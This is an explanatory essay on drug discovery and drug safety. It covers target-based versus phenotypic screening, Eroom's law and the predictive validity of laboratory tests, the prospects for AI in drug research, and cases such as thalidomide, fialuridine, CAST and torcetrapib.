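The team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make cancer cells that lacked each protein, then gave them the drug. A drug that kills cells only by acting on a protein should not harm cells without it. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that all ten drugs still killed the cells in every edited cell line the team examined. The edited cells were also alive before treatment, so they could evidently survive without the protein.

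The team found that one drug, OTS964, blocks CDK11, a protein that cancer cells seem to need in order to divide. Its developers had thought it blocked a different protein, PBK. The researchers now consider CDK11 a promising drug target. The developers had used a wrong theory to make a compound that killed cancer cells, and a careful experiment on that compound then led to a better theory.

Ten drugs is a small sample, and all were in development at the time, so the result doesn't show that approved cancer drugs are usually mislabelled. The team also used long-established laboratory cell lines, which may behave differently from tumours in patients. But the approval counts leave out drugs in development, and about 97% of attempts to take a cancer drug through trials for a particular use end without FDA approval. If many of those drugs never worked through their stated targets, some of the attempts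 failed because researchers checked the theory poorly, and better experiments could have caught the mistake before patients took the drug.

The idea that each drug has one true target may be too simple. Sanford Burnham Prebys' *Computational deep dive surfaces unexplored world of cancer drug targets* (2025) describes DeepTarget, software that predicts both the direct and indirect targets of cancer drugs. Sanju Sinha, a researcher at the institute, points out that most of these molecules did not evolve to do one particular job, and calls it tunnel vision to treat everything outside the main target as a side effect.

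### The missing failures

The 2011 count of first-in-class drugs, 17 from target-based projects and 28 from phenotypic ones, can't show which strategy succeeds more often without the number of projects of each kind. If companies ran 1,000 target-based projects and 100 phenotypic ones, the success rates were 1.7% and 28%. If they ran 100 target-based projects and 1,000 phenotypic ones, the rates were 17% and 2.8%. Even the true success rates wouldn't show which strategy is better without the cost of each attempt.

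Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* tries to fill the gap with general knowledge about the industry. It argues that phenotypic screening's lead is highly significant because companies strongly favoured target-based work. But the median delay between the publication of an idea and the approval of a drug was 22 years, so the typical drug approved between 1999 and 2008 came from an idea published between about 1977 and 1986, when most companies had not yet switched to targets. The industry's preferences in the 1990s are therefore weak evidence of how many projects of each kind were competing to produce those approvals.

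In 2018, three analysts at Vertex Pharmaceuticals came closer to counting every attempt, including failures. They used a commercial database of drug projects worldwide from 1996 to 2016, counted each use of a drug for a particular disease as a separate project, and grouped projects that tried the same mechanism against the same disease. Of the finished projects, 3,927 had succeeded, meaning that the developer had at least applied for approval, and 13,488 had stopped, a success rate of about 23%.

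Success rates varied widely between mechanisms. Among the 100 mechanisms with the most finished projects, those aimed at bacteria, viruses and other pathogens succeeded about 70% of the time, while those aimed at most kinds of human target succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. Drugs to block ACAT, the enzyme that the ezetimibe project first targeted, failed 28 times against hardened arteries and never succeeded.

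A correct theory did not guarantee a drug either. Blocking renin, an enzyme that acts earlier in the same hormone system as captopril's target, lowers blood pressure, but 23 of 24 projects to block it failed, mainly because the body did not absorb or handle the compounds well. Only 2 of 49 projects against NS5B, a hepatitis C protein, succeeded, but one of those produced sofosbuvir, which helped transform treatment of the disease.

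The Vertex figures also show how a shared theory can lead to many failures. The analysts found 193 combinations of mechanism and disease with at least five abandoned projects and no success, which together accounted for 1,580 projects. Some companies probably started at about the same time based on the same published evidence, and others copied their competitors. When many teams rely on one explanation, their projects are not independent, and all of them can fail if it is wrong.

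These figures are still not enough to decide between the two strategies. The database records what a drug is supposed to do, not how researchers found it. The analysts also removed drugs whose mechanism was unknown or too varied to classify, which would have excluded some drugs found by phenotypic screening, both failures and successes. They measured how often particular theories about disease led to a drug, but nobody has a matching figure from the same data for projects that began without a theory.

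### What the counts do establish

A list of successes is good evidence of what is possible, even when it provides little information about the odds. Both strategies have produced first-in-class drugs, even under the narrowest definition of phenotypic screening. It is also not rare for a drug to be approved without a known mechanism, as ezetimibe was. Eder's team judged the mechanism unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 drugs found without a target.

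The target-based lead among followers, 83 drugs to 30, is also fairly secure as a description of what companies did, because reversing it would require reclassifying many drugs. But the lead probably reflects the task more than the strategy, since a company developing a follower starts with a proven target.

Calculating the success rate of each strategy requires records of how projects began, including the ones that failed. Some companies have started to publish parts of these records. Swinney and Lee cite a review of phenotypic screening at Novartis between 2011 and 2015, when such screens became a much larger share of the company's total. If ideas from those years take as long to become drugs as earlier ones did, many of the drugs will not reach patients until the 2030s.

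## Why did new drugs cost more as biology advanced?

Nobody knows the success rate of each discovery strategy, but the industry's overall research spending per approved drug can be measured. It rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though many techniques for finding drugs became hundreds or thousands of times faster. One likely explanation is that companies' tests became worse, on average, at predicting what would help patients, and that this cancelled out the gains in speed. The mathematics behind this idea is sound and some striking historical examples support it, but nobody has directly measured the decline in the tests' predictive accuracy.

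Jack Scannell and three co-authors named the trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list improvements that should have lowered costs. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds in a year. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take at most a thousandth of the hours it had taken 50 years earlier, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Yet drug candidates were more likely to fail in human trials than in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of a new drug.

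Drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, so spending per approval rose because total spending rose. Spending per approval is a crude measure, because it counts a minor improvement the same as a cure, and an approval in the 1960s did not mean what it means today. But these flaws alone would have to be enormous to produce a hundredfold change.

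The decline stopped in about 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled. It is less clear whether productivity has recovered. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) described an upturn, but Scannell said in 2026 that the number of drugs per billion dollars had been roughly flat since 2010. Ringel's team attributed the upturn partly to genetics, which helps companies match a drug to the patients whose disease it fits, and partly to managers who became more willing to look for evidence that a project would fail. But the average new drug now treats fewer patients, because more new drugs are for rare diseases.

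### The causes proposed in 2012

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, summarised in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that a new drug has to compete with all the good old ones, most of which are now cheap. The "cautious regulator" problem is that drug scandals lead to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax. "Throw money at it" was companies' habit of responding to trouble with more staff and bigger budgets, which they could afford while profits were high. "Basic research–brute force bias" was a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and fast screening improve the odds that a compound will work in people.

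Competition, regulation and overspending could all raise costs even if the laboratory science worked well. Brute-force bias is the only one of the four explanations that accounts for why better tools did not help more, and Scannell later developed it. He still thinks all four are broadly right for 1950 to 2010, though he would rename the "cautious regulator" because regulators mostly reflect public expectations.

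A more familiar explanation is that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely specify what made the early discoveries easy. If the only evidence that a drug was easy to find is that somebody found it cheaply, the explanation is circular. The early discoveries may also have been harder than this explanation implies.

### How much a slightly better test is worth

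Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a search through many candidates, few of which would work in patients. Researchers can't try them all in people, so they score each one with a cheaper test, such as a cell culture or a sick mouse, and take the best scorers forward. The result depends on how many candidates they test and on the test's predictive validity, which is the correlation, across candidates, between the test's score and how well the candidate works in patients. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is no better than choosing at random.

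Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Researchers can often make a test more reliable by using more animals, but if the animals respond to the drug differently from people, a larger experiment will only give the same misleading result more consistently.

A simplified example shows how the number of candidates and the quality of the test trade off. It is an illustration, not a calculation from the paper. Suppose that scores and true values both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. A candidate with score *s* then has an expected true value of *r* × *s*. If *m*(*N*) is the average top score among *N* candidates, the expected true value of the top scorer is

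*r* × *m*(*N*)

| Candidates tested (*N*) | Average top score, *m*(*N*) | Expected true value if *r* = 0.25 | Expected true value if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 2.43 |

A company that tests 100 candidates with the better test can expect a slightly better drug than one that tests a million with the worse test. Each additional candidate is less likely than the last to beat the best so far, so running 10,000 times as many tests less than doubles the top score. Doubling the correlation doubles the expected result, however many candidates are tested.

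By the same formula, a company that tests 100 candidates and improves its test from 0.4 to 0.5 gains as much as it would by testing about 700 candidates with the old test. If it already tests 10,000, the same improvement is equivalent to testing roughly 800,000. Better tests are therefore more valuable to companies that can already screen quickly.

Scannell and Bosley's own model sets a minimum true value that a candidate needs to succeed in patients, and calculates what fraction of the candidates that pass the test also meet it. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number tested. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and a company tests 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chosen candidate's chance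 of working, from 5% to 10%. To get the same gain with the old test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

Many drug researchers would dismiss a 0.1 difference in correlation as experimental noise. They would need hundreds of samples to distinguish confidently between correlations of even 0.5 and 0.7. But a tenfold increase in screening speed is easy to measure and report to a manager. This may explain why companies sometimes replaced a test with a faster but worse one without realising what they had lost.

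The result applies only when good candidates are rare, below about 10%, so it is more relevant to laboratory research than to late human trials. Speed also matters a great deal once a test is good, but hardly at all when the correlation is near zero. The main calculations assume bell curves, but Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results. They think the model applies to any search that filters many possibilities for a few good ones, which in principle includes choosing among AI models by their test scores.

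Companies usually run several tests in a row, but this helps less than one might expect. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 with the outcome and with each other find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they pass are good. A second test can even make the choice worse if it correlates closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. A mouse experiment that confirms a cell experiment is therefore weak evidence if both could be wrong for the same reason.

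### Two searches for drugs against infection

Domagk found Prontosil in the early 1930s after testing only several hundred dyes in infected mice. Decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens against bacterial proteins, each with up to 500,000 compounds. It found five compounds worth developing further, but no broad-spectrum drug fit for human trials. Scannell and colleagues report that 34 companies ran more than 125 such screens without producing a credible candidate.

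The proteins were reasonable targets, because bacteria need them to survive and people have nothing very similar. But a compound that blocks an isolated protein may never reach it in a living bacterium, which has barriers to keep chemicals out and pumps to remove them. Some of the proteins may also matter less to bacteria inside a patient than to bacteria in a dish. Domagk's experiments on mice tested for all of this at once, because a dye could protect a mouse only if the dye, or something it turned into, got into the bacteria and stopped the infection.

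Scannell and colleagues calculate that the top scorer among 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the top scorer among ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. They assumed those correlations because nobody knows the real ones. The companies also had a harder task than Domagk, since they wanted drugs against many kinds of bacteria, and their compound collections were poorly suited to finding them. But the industry had found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like Domagk's, so the harder task is probably not the whole explanation.

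Hepatitis C shows that a good drug test does not have to be lifelike in every way. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. A decade later they created replicons, shortened copies of the virus's genetic material that multiply inside cells. Replicons lack the parts that form the virus's outer structure but contain the machinery that copies its genes. That was enough for researchers to find or improve all the first drugs that act directly on the virus, including sofosbuvir and daclatasvir.

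### Why good tests fall out of use

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry ended up with worse tests because good tests fell out of use once they had led to good drugs. Animal tests of stomach acid, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. When the patents on those drugs expired, cheap copies became available, and companies had little reason to look for more, even though the tests still worked as well as ever.

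Researchers can go on using a bad test for decades because it does not help them find the drugs that would make it redundant. Companies move from diseases they can treat well to diseases for which they have only poor tests, such as advanced Alzheimer's. The average quality of the tests in use can therefore fall even if no individual test gets worse and scientists know more about every disease.

Cancer research shows how this can happen. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely tested compounds on two mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. These cells multiply quickly and die fairly easily when a drug damages their DNA. The tests helped find drugs that cure some rare cancers that behave the same way, including childhood leukaemias, but the drugs did much less for most advanced cancers. Some blood cancers double in size in one to four days,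 while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scannell and colleagues would say that slow-growing cancers lay outside the tests' "domain of validity", the range of conditions in which their results can be trusted.

Companies also have little incentive to build better tests, even though Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the overall predictive validity of laboratory research by 0.1 would be worth nearly as much to a drug company as doubling the profit on each drug it sells. A company can patent a new molecule, but once early trials show that a new way of treating a disease works, competitors can copy the idea without paying for the test that led to it. Academic scientists could do the work instead, but checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do is slow and rarely leads to a famous paper.

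### Why a well-understood target can still mislead

Researchers can know exactly what a target does and still be wrong about how much it matters to patients. *Reductionism and proxy failure*, a 2024 commentary, argues that scientists begin by studying a small part of a system because it is easier to measure, then try to improve their results on that part, and slowly lose touch with what they set out to understand. In target-based discovery, the part is usually a single protein.

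Each step in a drug project can look successful even when early results are poor predictors of benefit to patients. Suppose binding to a protein has a correlation of 0.7 with the effect on cells, which has the same correlation with the effect in animals, which in turn has the same correlation with the benefit to patients. If the errors at each step are independent, the correlation between binding and benefit is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Researchers who check each test only against the next one would see three fairly good correlations and miss the weak one between binding and benefit.

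Scannell told Lubroth that the meaning of "target" has also changed. In James Black's day, pharmacologists knew of a receptor only through the effects of chemicals on living tissue, so they already knew that a drug could act on it. By the 1990s a target usually meant the protein made by a particular gene, and researchers could not be sure that a drug could act on it. Companies also tended to look first for the compounds that bound most strongly, and often found later that these had other flaws they could not fix. By contrast, some work on ulcer drugs in the 1970s used live animals, so researchers could measure stomach acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug in the same experiment.

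Knowing what causes a disease does not guarantee a good way to test drugs for it. Most strokes happen when something blocks the blood supply to part of the brain, and researchers can create the same blockage in animals. By 2007, they had tested at least 883 candidate stroke drugs in animals and 97 in people, but only two, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, had clearly worked in people. In published animal studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the failed trials typically received it after five hours. Animal studies also tended to measure the size of the damaged area, while the main human trials measured how well patients recovered.

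Biological knowledge still helps in choosing drugs. Scannell and colleagues note that projects with human genetic evidence for their target are about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. The evidence is strongest when a fault in a single gene causes a disease very similar to the one the drug is meant to treat. Such evidence comes from people, so it depends less on whether a mouse or a dish of cells resembles a patient. Knowing the mechanism can improve predictions, but Shaywitz points out in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that a good test in cells or animals can also predict what will happen in patients when nobody can fully explain why.

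### Regulation, competition and what the evidence can settle

Stricter regulation is the most obvious rival explanation. The US Congress tightened drug law in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and companies have since had to do much more work before and during human trials, which raised costs directly. It may also have worsened companies' choices by delaying when they learn how people respond. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, point out that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. As Scannell puts it, "people are a pretty good model of people." But he doesn't want to return to the 1950s, when doctors often treated patients as experimental material.

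Competition from old drugs has grown too. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. In Scannell and Bosley's model, better old drugs raise the standard a new one has to meet. Fewer candidates are then good enough, so more of the ones a test selects will fail, even if the test's predictive validity has not changed.

The long decline stopped after 2010 even though old drugs had not gone away, which helps somewhat in separating these explanations. One proposed reason is that genetics gave researchers better tests for some rare diseases. This fits Scannell's account, but companies also changed which diseases they worked on, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tests.

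Measuring a test's predictive validity directly would be better, but it is very difficult. Researchers would need to know how a representative set of candidates performs in people, including those the test rejected, which almost never reach a trial. Without such data, inferring that a test was good because it led to successful drugs would be as circular as the argument about low-hanging fruit. Scannell and colleagues suggest developing a method for rating tests using one set of old projects, then seeing whether it can identify the good tests in another set. Until someone does this on a large scale, declining predictive validity remains a plausible major cause of Eroom's law, but its exact contribution is unknown.

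### Whether AI will change the trend

AI can generate and test candidates on a computer far faster than earlier methods. In his 2026 interview with Lubroth, Scannell said that training AI on data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." Scannell and Singh warn that some of the first AI drug companies chose biological tests because the tests produced convenient data for machine learning, and so automated the production of false positives.

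Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start with a good test and use AI to run it at larger scale. The illustrative table supports this view: with a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 candidates to a million nearly doubles the expected value of the best one. But he thinks the boldest predictions for AI in drug research are "preposterous", partly because computing power can't make up for missing data about human disease. He has a stake in the debate, since he runs a small drug company and advises several others, including some that use AI.

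In a 2026 review, Scannell, Shaywitz, Andreas Bender and others found little evidence so far that AI had improved results for patients. Shaywitz reports that the team modelled equal improvements at different stages of drug development and found that raising success rates in human trials, especially around phase 2, would help most. Much of the work on AI has gone into an earlier stage, finding molecules that bind to a target. Databases already list more than a million biologically active molecules, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. According to supplementary material for *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a search for such molecules covers only some of the properties a drug needs.

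If AI makes drug candidates cheap to produce, more of them will have to wait for trials. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares phase 2 to a single slow toll booth, where a faster car doesn't get anyone through sooner. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, worries that companies will also keep working on the same ideas. According to Koller's figures, which Shaywitz reports, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

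Scannell expects the largest gains to come only after companies reorganise their research around AI, and compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old belts and shafts, so productivity barely rose. It improved greatly over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt factories to bring power to each workstation. He suspects that many AI drug companies have added AI without yet reorganising their research.

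## Can a drug be safe if nobody knows how it works?

A drug can be safe enough for ordinary use even if nobody knows its mechanism. Doctors have used lithium, paracetamol and general anaesthetics for decades without an agreed explanation of how they work. Testing and experience were enough for these drugs because their main dangers appeared often and early enough for doctors to learn to manage them. Testing has failed badly with other drugs, and reasoning from a mechanism has also failed, sometimes with targets that researchers understood well.

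### Three drugs without an agreed mechanism

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, injected guinea pigs with lithium salts in the 1940s while testing a mistaken theory about mania. The animals became calm, so he tried lithium on ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they improved. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium blocks, but they don't agree on which of these effects steadies mood. The dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons, and one of Cade's early patients died of lithium poisoning. Doctors now manage the danger with regular blood tests, usually aiming for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles of lithium per litre. Signs of poisoning often begin at about 1.5.

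Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the United States, became a common household painkiller in the 1950s. Researchers still argue about how it relieves pain, but they know how an overdose damages the liver. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product, which a substance called glutathione neutralises. A large overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then destroys liver cells. Researchers worked this out in the early 1970s, and their discovery led to an antidote, acetylcysteine, which the liver uses to make more glutathione. Understanding how the drug causes harm allowed doctors to treat overdoses without knowing how it relieves pain.

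A Boston dentist gave the first famous public demonstration of ether in 1846. Around 1900, two scientists independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the stronger it is, and for decades many researchers believed that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most now think they act on proteins, though how this produces unconsciousness is still unsettled. Anaesthetists didn't need to wait for the answer, because they watch the patient's breathing and pulse throughout the operation and can reduce the dose within minutes.

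These three drugs are also among those that stayed in use. Phenacetin, a close relative of paracetamol, was a popular painkiller for most of a century before regulators withdrew it because it damaged the kidneys of heavy users. A list of old drugs still in use therefore understates how much harm patients suffered while doctors learned which drugs were safe.

US law requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug is safe for the use on its label. It does not require the drug to be completely harmless, and no drug is. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guide for drug companies, explains that reviewers weigh a drug's known risks, and the remaining uncertainty, against its benefits. They usually accept less safety data for a drug that treats a fatal disease than for one that treats a mild condition.

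None of the usual safeguards requires knowing how a drug works. They are phased trials with rising doses, comparison with similar patients who don't take the drug, and monitoring after approval, with withdrawal if necessary.

The comparison matters most when the harm also occurs in people who never took the drug. In a trial published in 2000, patients on the painkiller rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on an older one, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule that out. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on safety data, warns of this problem with comparing one drug against another. A later trial against a placebo also found more heart attacks with rofecoxib, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. *Beyond Body Weight* points out that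 the animal studies and short-term human data had looked reassuring.

### How rare a harm can a trial detect?

Suppose a drug causes a particular harm in each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a trial of *n* patients contains no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

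Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients.

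| Patients, none with the harm | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Chance that a trial this size misses a harm striking 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

A trial of 3,000 patients is large for phase 3, but if none of them has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about three in four such trials will contain no cases. Among a million people who later take the drug, about 100 would have the side effect.

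Regulators openly accept that trials before approval can miss rare harms. For long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions, the European Medicines Agency guideline calls for about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. It does not expect developers to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The FDA likewise expects some risks to emerge only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug. For example, the anaesthetic halothane severely damages the liver in perhaps one adult in 10,000 or fewer, and doctors recognised the problem from case reports after the drug had come into wide use.

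The rule of three is also of little use when the harm has other common causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 emergency patients given methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they added comparison groups.

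A count of zero adverse effects also depends on how hard anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators searched for harm and how long they followed the patients.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill. According to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018), the drug put about 60% of patients to sleep, but not mice or rats. Because the rodents survived very large doses, the company declared the drug completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness.

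This was poor reasoning even by the standards of the time. The drug did not make rodents sleepy, which was already a sign that they responded to it differently from people. An adult animal's survival is also very weak evidence about what a drug does to an embryo. Companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s, and Grünenthal had no study comparing the babies of women who took thalidomide with those of women who didn't. A single dose in the first three months of pregnancy could leave a baby with shortened or missing limbs. By the time the company withdrew the drug in 1961, it may have caused birth defects in nearly 10,000 children, about half of whom survived childhood.

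Testing thalidomide in pregnant mice or rats might have made things worse by giving false reassurance. Mice do not develop the typical defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause them in people, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. Researchers later found that the drug does harm the embryos of rabbits and chicks, as *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* notes. Regulators now normally expect companies to test for birth defects in two species, usually rats and rabbits.

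The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug. She thought the company's safety evidence was inadequate and worried about reports of nerve damage in adults. At first she had no theory about harm to embryos. Companies had been required to submit evidence of safety since 1938. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required them to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works, to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it, and to report side effects. The amendments did not require anyone to explain how a drug works.

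The explanation came much later. In 2010, researchers found that thalidomide attaches to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to mark proteins for destruction. In *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (2018), Donovan, An and colleagues showed that the drug makes this machinery destroy SALL4, a protein that helps control limb growth. They treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two related drugs, and SALL4 was the only protein that the cells lost with all three. People born with a fault in the SALL4 gene can have similar deformities, and doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide victims. Rodents are doubly protected because both their cereblon and their SALL4 differ slightly from the human versions. Thalidomide also makes cells destroy many other proteins, and some of these may contribute to the deformities.

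Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape think this case shows why researchers should understand a drug's molecular interactions before it goes on sale. But the explanation took 61 years and needed tools nobody had in 1957, so such a rule would have kept nearly every drug of the period off the market, including the good ones. Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, identified the cause in 1961 by noticing what the mothers of the affected babies had taken. A careful study of pregnant patients could have revealed the same pattern after far fewer births.

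The FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998, 20 years before Donovan's team published its explanation, and set strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Such rules work only if people follow them, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports a new generation of affected children in Brazil.

### Fialuridine

Careful testing can also fail. Fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, resembled a building block of DNA. The virus would build the drug into its own DNA and then have trouble multiplying. In a trial that began in 1992 at the US National Institutes of Health, 24 patients took fialuridine for 28 days. Their virus levels fell, and the side effects during treatment were mild. In March 1993 the researchers began a trial in which 15 patients were to take 0.10 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day for 24 weeks.

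For the first eight weeks the results looked excellent. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver failed, and the researchers stopped the trial the next day. But the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. Seven developed severe liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

Before this trial, researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, including a six-month study in mice. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) found nothing in the animal results to suggest what would happen, and no other test available at the time that would have predicted it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, read the FDA's summary of the animal studies and thought they pointed strongly to liver damage. The Institute of Medicine's review also lists changes in the liver cells of some monkeys,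 at doses at least 300 times those in the trial. A drug often damages several organs at such doses, so the disagreement is about how seriously to take one faint sign among many.

Hepatitis B made the drug's harm harder to recognise. Doctors usually detect liver damage from enzymes that leak into the blood, but in hepatitis B the same enzymes often rise when the immune system is clearing the virus. The investigators, the companies and the FDA therefore agreed that a rise in one of these enzymes would not be a reason to reduce the dose. This was not the decisive mistake, because the enzymes barely rose in the patients who died.

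A man from the 28-day trial had also died of liver failure, four months after his last dose. He had gallbladder surgery in between, so the investigators could not tell whether fialuridine had caused his death. According to the Institute of Medicine, they stopped the later trial as quickly as they did because they remembered his case. They were still too late for most of the patients, because ten had enrolled within a month of each other, and when the first fell ill, the others had been taking the drug for about as long.

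Fialuridine probably killed these patients by damaging their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and human cells build the drug into it. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that human mitochondria have a transporter for the drug that mouse mitochondria lack. The researchers gave a high dose to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells, and all of them were lethargic within three days. Ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. The team could also detect damage in the mice with human liver cells at a lower dose, ten times the human one. Ordinary mice had very low predictive validity for this harm. A better animal would have exposed it, but researchers did not have one until two decades after the deaths.

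Partial knowledge of the mechanism could still have helped researchers design the trial. The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers follow patients for at least six months after treatment with any drug that might alter DNA, a rule they can apply without predicting liver failure.

### CAST and torcetrapib

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are more likely to die suddenly. When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors came to see the extra beats as possible triggers of a fatal rhythm. They had drugs that suppressed these beats, and according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they treated hospital patients on this theory for two decades without evidence that the treatment helped.

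The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested the theory. Researchers first gave the drugs to patients with at least six extra beats an hour and continued only with those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so every patient who continued had responded as the theory required. They then assigned 755 of these patients at random to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were also 3.6 times as likely to die from abnormal heart rhythms.

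An earlier trial of another drug of this kind, lorcainide, had contained a warning. Researchers gave lorcainide to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Six weeks later, 9 people in the lorcainide group had died, compared with 1 in the placebo group. Among the survivors with heart recordings, severe rhythm problems were much less common on lorcainide, and the researchers called it an effective drug for abnormal rhythms. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the trial as an example of how misleading it is to measure a secondary result only in patients who live long enough to provide it.

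The doctors were right that extra beats went with a higher risk of death and that the drugs suppressed these beats, but they wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats would remove the risk. Extra beats can simply be a sign of damaged heart muscle. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which in damaged muscle can start the rhythms that the doctors wanted to prevent.

Torcetrapib had a better theory behind it. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles ("good cholesterol") to LDL particles, which help clog arteries. *Unravelling HDL* describes genetic evidence that people who inherit less active versions of CETP tend to have more HDL cholesterol, less LDL cholesterol and less heart disease. Blocking CETP also protected the arteries of rabbits. In patients, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by nearly 25%.

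Pfizer tested torcetrapib in a trial called ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients who had heart disease or diabetes. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. The company planned to follow them for about four and a half years but stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports increases on torcetrapib of 1.2 percentage points in heart attacks, strokes and similar events and 0.4 points in deaths. With about 7,500 patients in each group, that is roughly 90 extra events and 30 extra deaths. A trial of a few hundred people would probably have missed both increases.

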